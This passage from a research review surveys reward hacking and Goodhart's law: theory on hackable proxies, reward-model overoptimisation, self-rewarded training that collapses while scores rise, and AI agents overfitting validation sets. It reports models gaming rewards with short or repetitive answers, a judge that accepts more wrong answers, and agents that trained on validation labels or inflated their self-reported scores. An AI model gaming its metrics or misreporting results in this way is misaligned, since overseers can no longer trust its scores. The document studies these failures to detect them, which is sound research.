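*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of behaviour that raises its expected value can lower the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because neglecting the kitchen never loses more than cleaning another room gains. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

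Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic half of the time and nothing else, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, its proxy reward is lower, at 0.4, but its true reward is 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised behaviour is possible, any proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy (every rule for choosing actions) exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

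For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result covers a system choosing from a fixed list of versions, but the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the system doesn't know. The definition is also very strict, since one wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking.

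Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward goes wrong in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees, and increased the optimisation pressure on the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

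They explain this geometrically, representing each reward as a direction in the space of possible behaviour and measuring the disagreement between two rewards by the angle θ between them. If θ is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. Eventually the agent reaches a limit on what it can do. To raise the proxy further, it must turn and move along that limit, which may lower the true reward. In the coding example, the limit is the fixed amount of effort.

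This leads to a rule for stopping early. The developer tracks how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of change in its behaviour, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but because it guards against the worst case, it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The developer also needs an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is set too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgement, which is a form of ground truth.

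Laidlaw and colleagues use a condition that is easier to meet. A proxy needs only to correlate with the true reward in the situations an existing "base" policy encounters, and they count it as hacked if optimising it leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulation with some self-driving cars, for example, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. When the researchers optimised average speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

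A developer can provably guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward by penalising departures from the situations and actions typical of the base policy. The weaker the correlation between the test score and true reward, the larger the penalty has to be. In experiments, this kind of penalty worked better than the usual one, which compares only the choice of actions. But a system that repeatedly replaces itself changes its base policy each time, so it would have to measure the correlation again for every new version, and each measurement requires ground truth.

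A small flaw in the proxy can still do a lot of harm if nothing restrains the optimisation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can earn the reward again. If the proxy also gives a small reward for being in a position from which the agent can reach the goal, the agent scores best on the proxy by staying in that position and never reaching the goal.

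Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the losses they describe disappear if the agent keeps every omitted quality constant, though they acknowledge that this is hard when the qualities are numerous and unknown. Another approach is for a person to keep revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy cannot be hackable in the sense Laidlaw and colleagues use.

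Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the true reward changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their proof assumes the true reward is bounded and depends on the proxy score. A single turning point is easy to find, but their method for finding it uses data on the true reward.

### Does every optimised measure fail?

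When errors are normally distributed, the system gains skill however hard it selects. This is a counterexample to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, which suggests that any measure fails once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) separates the possible outcomes by what happens as selection becomes stricter.

| Form | Expected skill under ever stricter selection | Example |
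|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative among top scorers | Heavy-tailed skill, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the score's correlation with skill among top scorers falls to zero | Normal skill and normal error |
| Weak | Stays below some limit short of the maximum | Light-tailed skill, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where skill is lowest |

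Their main addition is to let error depend on skill. In their example of the strong form, skill averages 1 across all candidates, and less skilled candidates tend to have larger errors. For one choice of the error's shape, candidates that score above a high threshold m have an expected skill of about 1/m², or 0.0001 at a threshold of 100. A lighter tail makes expected skill fall faster in this example, so heavier tails aren't always worse.

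Dependence between skill and error can also turn a gain into a loss when both are normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the benign outcome still occurs under dependence if skill varies more than error does. Suppose instead that the variance of skill is 1, the variance of error is 4 and their correlation is −0.75, perhaps because the candidates that have specialised most in the test have learned least. The scores then have exactly the same distribution as in the earlier normal case, so no analysis of the scores alone could tell the two cases apart. The best of 1,000 again averages 4.6, but the winner's expected skill is now −1.1 instead of 2.3, which is worse than that of a typical candidate.

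The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which would be harmless if they were independent of quality. Yet other researchers have found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers quality (see "Experiments in which models train on their own judgments"). Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, which would explain the discrepancy. Selecting the highest scores can also fail when scores are right on average at every level of skill. If a test measures mediocre candidates very noisily and all others exactly, the highest scores will mostly go to lucky mediocre candidates.

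Capping the score rules out the unlimited errors of the heavy-tailed case, but a program that has memorised the tests can still pass 100% of them and outscore one that passes 95% without memorising them. A cap can also create a new fault. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developer capped its reward, the agent would have no incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

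The general claim therefore needs a further condition, such as heavy-tailed errors, errors that are larger for worse candidates, or an omitted quality that competes with a measured one. Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI systems will probably meet such a condition. They note that training never exactly achieves its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search for the best solution is imperfect. The objective also doesn't capture everything the developer wants. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tails of the remaining error or locate the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" and call for a limit on optimisation.

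They argue convincingly that some deviation is unavoidable, but error is also unavoidable in the normal case, where selection still produces real gains. Not knowing which form the error takes is no evidence for the worst one. Their argument for the worst form is that the error can grow along any of the many qualities the objective omits. This is plausible for systems that do many kinds of work, but an omitted quality suffers only if raising the score draws effort from it or otherwise damages it. They also acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions.

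A developer can learn about the error in a test's scores when ground truth is available. Maintainers, for example, can judge a patch without writing down a formula for good code. A random sample of 100 patches would probably miss an error that affects one in 10,000, but the developer can have maintainers review the top scorers, where selection concentrates such errors. In the heavy-tailed case, reviewing a few winners would show that candidates with scores around 56 have ordinary skill.

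A system without ground truth has much less evidence for judging whether it is improving. It can look for outlying scores, but an outlier may be a measurement error or a breakthrough. When an agent neglects a quality the test omits, there may be no outlier at all, because the score keeps rising just as smoothly after the actual value of the agent's work has begun to fall.

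## Experiments in which models train on their own judgments

Researchers can detect when a model's skill falls while its score rises if they keep the correct answers out of training and use them only to measure the result. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems because a program can check a final number exactly.

### A reward model that stood in for people

Measuring how far optimisation against a reward model goes wrong would take many human judgments, because people would have to rate the language model's answers again at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then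 optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved. The gain in gold score, R, followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning, in which repeated small updates make highly rewarded answers more likely:

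Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

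Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000. That is sixty times as many samples, but it increases d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

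A developer could use these formulas to decide when to stop, but would need gold scores to estimate α and β. The proxy score kept growing roughly in proportion to d, and the researchers found no formula that fitted it well. Their reinforcement learning formula also implies that training a new proxy on newly labeled comparisons k times along the way would raise the final gold score by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time, an assumption the researchers did not test.

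The gold model was a proxy for human preferences. It also had the same architecture as the smaller models, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not reveal. Later researchers often replaced the gold model with exact answers, which removes this weakness. Many also replaced the trained reward model with the language model's own votes, confidence or verdicts, so that training needs no human labels. According to Zhou, work done between the gold-model experiment and these later ones had shown that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation but doesn't end it.

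### Rewards from votes and confidence

An *intrinsic reward* is a training signal made only from the model's own outputs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five intrinsic rewards, including majority voting.

In majority voting, the model writes several solutions to a problem, say eight, and a program finds the most common final answer. Each solution with that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. If five solutions end in 12 and three in 15, training favours 12 whether or not it is right.

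Suppose the model gives the majority answer with probability p. Optimising fully against this reward would change the probability to

p′ = pg / (pg + 1 − p)

where g is a factor greater than 1 that depends on how heavily training penalises change. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are g times what they were. If p starts at 0.4 and g is 2, three such steps raise p to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84, and after eight steps it exceeds 0.99. A real update goes only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up giving its initial majority answer every time, as long as the majority doesn't change and each update has some effect. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so this is sharpening in the sense described earlier.

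Confidence rewards are based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own solution, rather than on a vote. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the solution. Every probability is below 1, so a longer solution nearly always scores lower. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. Models trained on this reward learned to write very short answers. Other versions reward low average uncertainty across the tokens. Adding predictable text lowers that average, so models trained on these rewards learned to repeat themselves.

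The main experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training on the correct answers, or better. Later, the voting reward kept rising, but test accuracy fell, as did the share of rewards that matched those the correct answers would have given. He et al. varied four training settings across the five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

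### Why the timing depends on the starting model

To see how training changes a model's answers, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On two it switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and on one it switched from right to wrong. If training amplifies the answers a model already tends to give, a model that starts with better answers should be able to train longer before its accuracy falls.

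They then trained seven models by majority vote and recorded each model's collapse step, the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were accurate. In one setting, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The researchers therefore propose the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a model for further training, and they describe it as needing no known answers. But a system without an answer key could not calculate it as defined, because the definition compares the rewards with those that correct answers would have given.

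Majority voting failed more often in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which covered mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Voting improved only models that had already had extra training on mathematical text. A general-purpose Qwen model gained on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, by which time it was converging on a single output to maximise agreement among its answers. Rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse in every setting.

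Rahman and colleagues took a Llama model that had failed and trained it on written-out reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems before the reinforcement learning. Majority voting then produced gains, which were larger if the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text as well. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, didn't work. The gains still depended on ground truth, because the researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer.

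Known answers can also affect the result when they are used to choose which version of a model to keep. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found that every intrinsic reward they tried eventually made the model worse, so they kept the version with the highest accuracy on a validation set. A Qwen3-8B model trained only to write shorter answers, and selected this way, averaged 63.1% across their benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for the untrained model and 62.6% for one trained on correct answers. A reward for brevity carries no information about which answers are right, so the gain probably came from ability the model already had. The weakest model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse from the start under every intrinsic reward.

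Researchers disagree about how much a better reward design can help. Although He and colleagues attribute the timing of collapse more to the starting model than to engineering choices, *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) got much better results from voting by changing how training used the votes. The method weights every answer according to its share of the vote. If even the leading answer has few votes, it penalises all the solutions, and it makes smaller updates on problems where the original model was inconsistent. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for ordinary majority voting and 51.4% for training on correct answers. A second model fell further short of training on correct answers, averaging 35.8% against 39.6%. So a developer can get most of the benefit of labels without having any, at least for a time. A score at the end of one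 training run does not establish how long the gain would last under further training.

### Small datasets and easy checks

He and colleagues found two exceptions to the pattern of rise and fall. The first was training on very few problems. Over 600 steps of majority voting, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more learned to exploit the reward. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions. Training on 32 problems also moved the model's behaviour only about half as far from the original as training on 512 did, so the researchers suspect that the model was memorising a few isolated answers without changing how it reasons in general.

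A further experiment trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model learned the wrong answers, yet it improved on two sets of competition problems. This improvement cannot have come from learning correct solutions to the 32. A system could therefore improve from a reward that is almost always wrong, so the reward is a poor guide to what training has done.

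The other exception was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic and is much easier than finding one. The researchers had the model judge its own solutions and used its verdicts as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions started above 60% and finished above 80%. The base version improved with one wording of the checking instructions but not with another, so an easy check was not enough unless the model could carry it out reliably.

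### A judge that accepts more wrong answers

Most problems are harder to check than Countdown. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the model favour answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers on an audit set of 1,319 other questions. The share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202.

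To see how this can happen, let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Right answers that pass make up at of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − a)f, so

pass rate = at + (1 − a)f

Take rounded figures close to Zhou's: an accuracy of 0.20, 96% of right answers accepted, and 65% of wrong answers accepted before training and 91% after. For every 1,000 answers:

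| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 of 200 | 520 of 800 | 0.712 |
| After training | 192 of 200 | 728 of 800 | 0.920 |

The pass rate rose only because the judge accepted 208 more wrong answers. Someone who saw only the pass rate could not distinguish this from a real improvement. If the judge had kept accepting 65% of wrong answers, a pass rate of 0.920 would have meant an accuracy of about 0.87.

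Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the proxy gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment it reached 0.735, out of a maximum of about 0.8. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 0.836, so the gap could be at most 0.164. It was 0.086.

Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, so the main result is closer to a stress test than to normal use. Accuracy also had little chance to rise. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the pass rate no longer drifted away from accuracy, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore explains the inflated pass rate but does not fully explain the flat accuracy. The pass rate became inflated in three of five runs with a 12-billion-parameter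 Gemma model.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou used a panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if every judge did. After the model trained against the single judge, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%, in the run where the panel performed best. When the panel supplied the reward, the share rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that played no part in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, because the model had learned errors that judges in general were more likely to accept.

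Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's did work, as described earlier. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and its verdict served as the training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so preventing rewards for wrong answers did not make the model more skilled.

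The repair also needs a judge that can do the task and an answer that a program can compare exactly. Zhou tested judges on programming problems, without any training, by having them choose among up to 16 candidate programs. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge became far more confident in its choice, but the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, and the gap between confidence and pass rate reached 0.59. Having the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it slightly for the smaller one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

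### Adding a few known answers

A model trained on its own judgments can become much more accurate when it is free to reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the same school mathematics problems as Zhou and a model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model wrote a full solution, then received the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers trained on correct answers.

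With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answers to 10% of the training problems into the judge's instructions, and accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training. When they did this for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly. The model saw these answers when judging solutions but not when writing them. The researchers suggest that the answers anchor the judge's idea of what is correct.

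The form of the reward, which is the logarithm of the judge's probability, may help explain why so few problems with known answers were enough. Suppose the judge has become so lenient that it gives two rival solutions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. Their rewards differ by only 0.01, so training barely favors one over the other. If the judge has the answer, it might give the right solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, and the rewards then differ by 4.6. One problem with a known answer would therefore affect training about 450 times as strongly as one without, which could make up for the rarity of such problems. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and a reward of only 0 or 1 would not have the same effect.

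Other experiments support using a few labels, though it matters how a developer combines them with unlabelled problems. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with known answers and 3,000 without. Simply adding a confidence reward for the unlabelled problems improved accuracy by 0.6 points over training on the labelled ones alone. Their own method tracks how the model's success rate on each problem changes during training. Where no answer is known, it counts a response as successful if it agrees with the majority answer. It uses only the unlabelled problems whose success rates change in a similar way to those of the labelled ones. This improved accuracy by 3.2 points, to 42.6%.

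The best method without labels reached 38.3% after training on 45,000 problems. Training on 1,000 labelled problems alone must have given more, about 39.4%, since the combined method's 42.6% was 3.2 points higher. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the combined method beat training on all 45,000 correct answers. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, also surpassed full labelling with 10% of the labels. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that performance could peak and then collapse when training used only a judge's rewards, and that adding verified rewards kept it steady.

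These known answers are used in training, so they can't also serve as an audit set. A model might learn to do well on problems like the labelled ones and still exploit the judge on others. The researchers knew that training had remained stable because they could also compare the model's other answers with correct ones. A developer with only 100 known answers has to decide how many to use for training and how many to hold back to check the result.

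### Gains by a model that did not train

A model that solves a problem it previously failed has not necessarily learned anything new, because it may have succeeded by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from a mathematics competition. The model never solved 25 of them. In a second run of the same test, with no training in between, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once.

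A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves a problem in 0.5% of its attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. A researcher who had trained the model between the two tests might therefore have mistaken chance successes for a new ability to solve 28% of the problems it had previously failed.

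The second test is a *frozen control*, in which the researchers put an untrained copy of the model through every step of the evaluation. Any gain this copy appears to make is a measurement error. Such errors affect more than rare successes. When Xu and colleagues took one answer to each of 200 easier problems, using the setting meant to make a model give its most likely answer, the untrained model seemed to learn to solve 6 and forget how to solve 9. Most of this variation came from how the server processed several requests together.

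All seven false gains on the competition problems rested on a single correct attempt, but requiring two did not eliminate false gains. When the researchers applied this rule to 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, comparing them in every order, the model still appeared to gain 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Because a single evaluation of the untrained model is a noisy baseline, they pooled all 11, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested statistically whether a trained model's success rate on each problem was higher. The untrained model showed no gains in any of 11 checks of this test.

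They then compared four ways of training the same model on problems from the same source. In the first, the model trained on those of its own solutions that agreed with the majority vote. In the second, it trained on those with the correct answer. The third used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The fourth was *distillation*, in which the model trained on correct solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The last column counts gains on the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

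| Training | Change in accuracy | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen control) | – | 0 of 22 |
| Own solutions that match the majority (three runs) | −1.5 to +3.3 points | 0 to 2 |
| Own solutions with the correct answer (one run) | +1.8 points | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on the majority vote (one run) | +1.6 points | 1 |
| Stronger model's correct solutions (three runs) | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 |

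The most informative comparison is between the third and last rows. In both, the researchers used correct answers to select the solutions, so the large difference comes from who wrote them. An answer key can be used to choose which of a model's own solutions to keep, but it doesn't supply a method that the model hardly ever produces. The statistics also ruled out that distillation had raised all success rates by the same proportion.

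The contrast between distillation and self-training concerns problems the model rarely solved. On the 10 it had never solved, distillation improved 5 and self-training improved 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training was also short, with three rounds and about 270 updates to a small set of added weights. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this kind of training and do not claim that self-training can never extend what a model can do.

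Average accuracy also hid losses. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training on the model's own correct solutions raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer reliably solve 106 problems that it had solved before. Measurement error would account for about 8 such losses.

In the comparison on competition problems, all three reinforcement learning runs, including the one in the table, ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. A run that the researchers tested on the larger set did not collapse. In one of the three collapsed runs, the votes would have looked healthiest to a system that monitored only them just as the model was failing. In one update just before the end, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the model's answers agreed with each other more often, while the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose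 from 47% to 96%.

A frozen control would not have revealed that Zhou's judge was inflating scores, because it measures how much scores vary by chance, not whether the test is biased. The untrained model's pass rate would have stayed the same, and the trained model's rise would have looked too large to be noise. A developer can use the control to show that a change in score is not due to chance, but also needs an audit set to show that the change reflects skill.

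### From small models to frontier models

The models trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the runs were short and used a single kind of reward. Frontier developers train much larger models for longer and on many rewards at once, including tests that run code. The rates and collapse times measured in the small models therefore can't be assumed to apply to frontier models.

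Size alone gave little protection within the range tested. Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In Zhou's experiment with suppressed reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter judge accepted the smallest share of wrong answers before training (44%) and the largest share afterwards (93%). Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that can.

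A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on a given test, which lowers the maximum gap of 1 − a. But developers tend to move on to tasks that their models cannot yet do well, where the maximum is high again. It is uncertain how close a frontier model's gap would come to that maximum. On difficult mathematics problems, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model was right 64% of the time when it could reason, and its gap before training was 0.086, far below the maximum of 0.36.

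These experiments also work only for tasks with an answer key. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold model, and Zhou could measure the gap because each problem had one correct number. Nobody has an equivalent list of answers for a task such as choosing a good research direction, so the same experiment can't establish whether a frontier model that trains on its own judgments is improving at it.

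## Experiments in which AI agents do research against a metric

An AI agent that chooses research directions has no list of correct choices, but it can often measure the results of its choices. For example, an agent looking for a better way to train image classifiers can train one and count how many labelled images the classifier gets right. People supply the labels, so unlike rewards that a model generates for itself, this score doesn't depend on a model's judgment of its own work. However, the score is based on one particular set of images, which the agent uses repeatedly.

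In a typical experiment, the agent starts with a simple training program. It edits the program, for instance by changing the network's architecture or the learning rate, and runs it. It then reads the trained model's score on a *validation set*, labelled examples on which the model is not supposed to train. If the score is a new best, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it usually undoes the edit. It uses the results so far to choose what to try next and repeats the cycle without human help, sometimes hundreds of times.

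A rising validation score can mislead the agent in two ways. If the agent repeatedly uses the same examples to choose what to try next, it may fit chance features of those examples. A gain from this *adaptive overfitting* vanishes on fresh examples of the same kind. A gain can also hold up on fresh examples but fail to *transfer* to another setting, such as a larger model or a different task. For example, a learning rate may improve a small network's accuracy on new photographs but be wrong for a network ten times as large.

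### Whether gains survive on fresh data

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) looked for adaptive overfitting on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and encyclopedia text. Their agent, a Claude Opus model, could submit trained models and see their validation scores, but not the validation examples. The researchers also scored each new best model on an audit set of the same size and hid the results from the agent. On all eight datasets, the validation and audit scores stayed close throughout the search.

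Human researchers have seen similar results. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image collections that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They compared the public leaderboards, which competitors could see during a contest, with the final rankings on separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

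Bertran and colleagues suggest that overfitting is rare because successful training methods are short to describe. To exploit chance features of 5,000 validation images, a method would have to contain a lot of information about those images. A description that specifies twelve layers, an optimiser and a batch size is too short to contain that information. To test this, the researchers had another agent read the record of a search and condense the winning method into a prompt of at most 64 tokens, or 32 in a stricter version. A fresh agent then built a model from the prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set, the original code or the record.

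The original agents had set a new best 41 times. For both prompt lengths, the rebuilt model's validation score was within 5% of the original's in 38 of these cases. Agents that received a blank prompt did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the later gains must have come through the prompt. For one language-modelling method, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8, when the prompt left out details such as the batch size.

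### What one-bit feedback can guarantee

In another experiment, the agent learned after each attempt only whether its new model had beaten the best so far on the validation set. The researchers call this a ladder mechanism, after a 2015 method by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that returns a rounded score. On all eight datasets, the agent's models did as well on the audit set as those of agents that saw exact validation scores, or slightly better.

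One-bit replies also let us calculate how wrong the validation score can be. Suppose the agent makes 50 attempts. The first always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the validation set has influenced the agent only through which six of the other 49 attempts were improvements. There are about 14 million possibilities, so the agent could have reached at most 14 million different models at this point, whichever examples the validation set contained. If the set is large enough to score all 14 million accurately at once, its score for the model the agent actually reached is also accurate.

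With N possible models and n validation examples, the validation accuracy of every model lies within

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of its true accuracy, except with probability δ. In the paper's example, n is 5,000 and the total chance of failure is 5%, divided equally among seven improvements, so δ is about 0.007. For the first improvement N is 1, and the margin is 2.4 percentage points. For the seventh N is 14 million, and the margin is 4.7 points. It only doubles because the formula uses the logarithm of N.

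If the agent saw exact scores instead, each attempt could return any of 5,001 replies, and the same calculation would allow an error of about 21 points after 50 attempts. That bound is far too loose for ordinary research of this kind, since the validation and audit scores stayed close even when agents saw exact scores. The bound is more useful with one-bit replies. On the five classification datasets, where the researchers applied a tighter version of it, the two scores never differed by more than 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins.

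The guarantee weakens as the search gets longer. With 500 attempts and 50 improvements, the margin for the last improvement grows to about 13 points, and reducing it to 4.7 points again would take about 37,000 validation examples. The researchers must also set the limits on attempts and improvements in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if they choose them after seeing how the search went.

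### When agents do overfit

The agents overfitted when the researchers made overfitting easy. In a stress test, the agents could open the validation examples and read the labels, and the researchers instructed them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Several tasks also had much smaller validation sets, and two had deliberate errors in the labels. Agents set a new best 102 times, and on 38 of those occasions the validation score was more than 10% better than the audit score.

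The agents achieved this by training on the validation examples, which is cruder than adaptive overfitting. The researchers changed the instructions and the access at the same time, and sometimes the data too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. But every exploit relied on direct access to the examples.

The reproduction test detected all 38 cases. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt could not recover the false part of the gain because it did not have the validation examples. The fresh agent also failed to reproduce the full gain in 6 of the 64 other cases. The test compares two validation scores, so a developer could run it without an audit set. The experiment doesn't establish whether the test would detect an agent that overfits more subtly.

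The close match between validation and audit scores in ordinary search seems to conflict with earlier reports that agents overfit during long searches. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem with agents working on past Kaggle contests. These agents set aside their own validation data, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own scores. Their standing against the human competitors peaked early and then declined.

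The researchers then had a separate program do the scoring instead of the agents, using labels that the agents could not see. They kept the same data split throughout, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final model. The agents now kept improving for 72 hours. Compared with self-reported scoring, their percentile rank among the competitors was 13.0 points higher after 24 hours and 18.4 points higher after 72.

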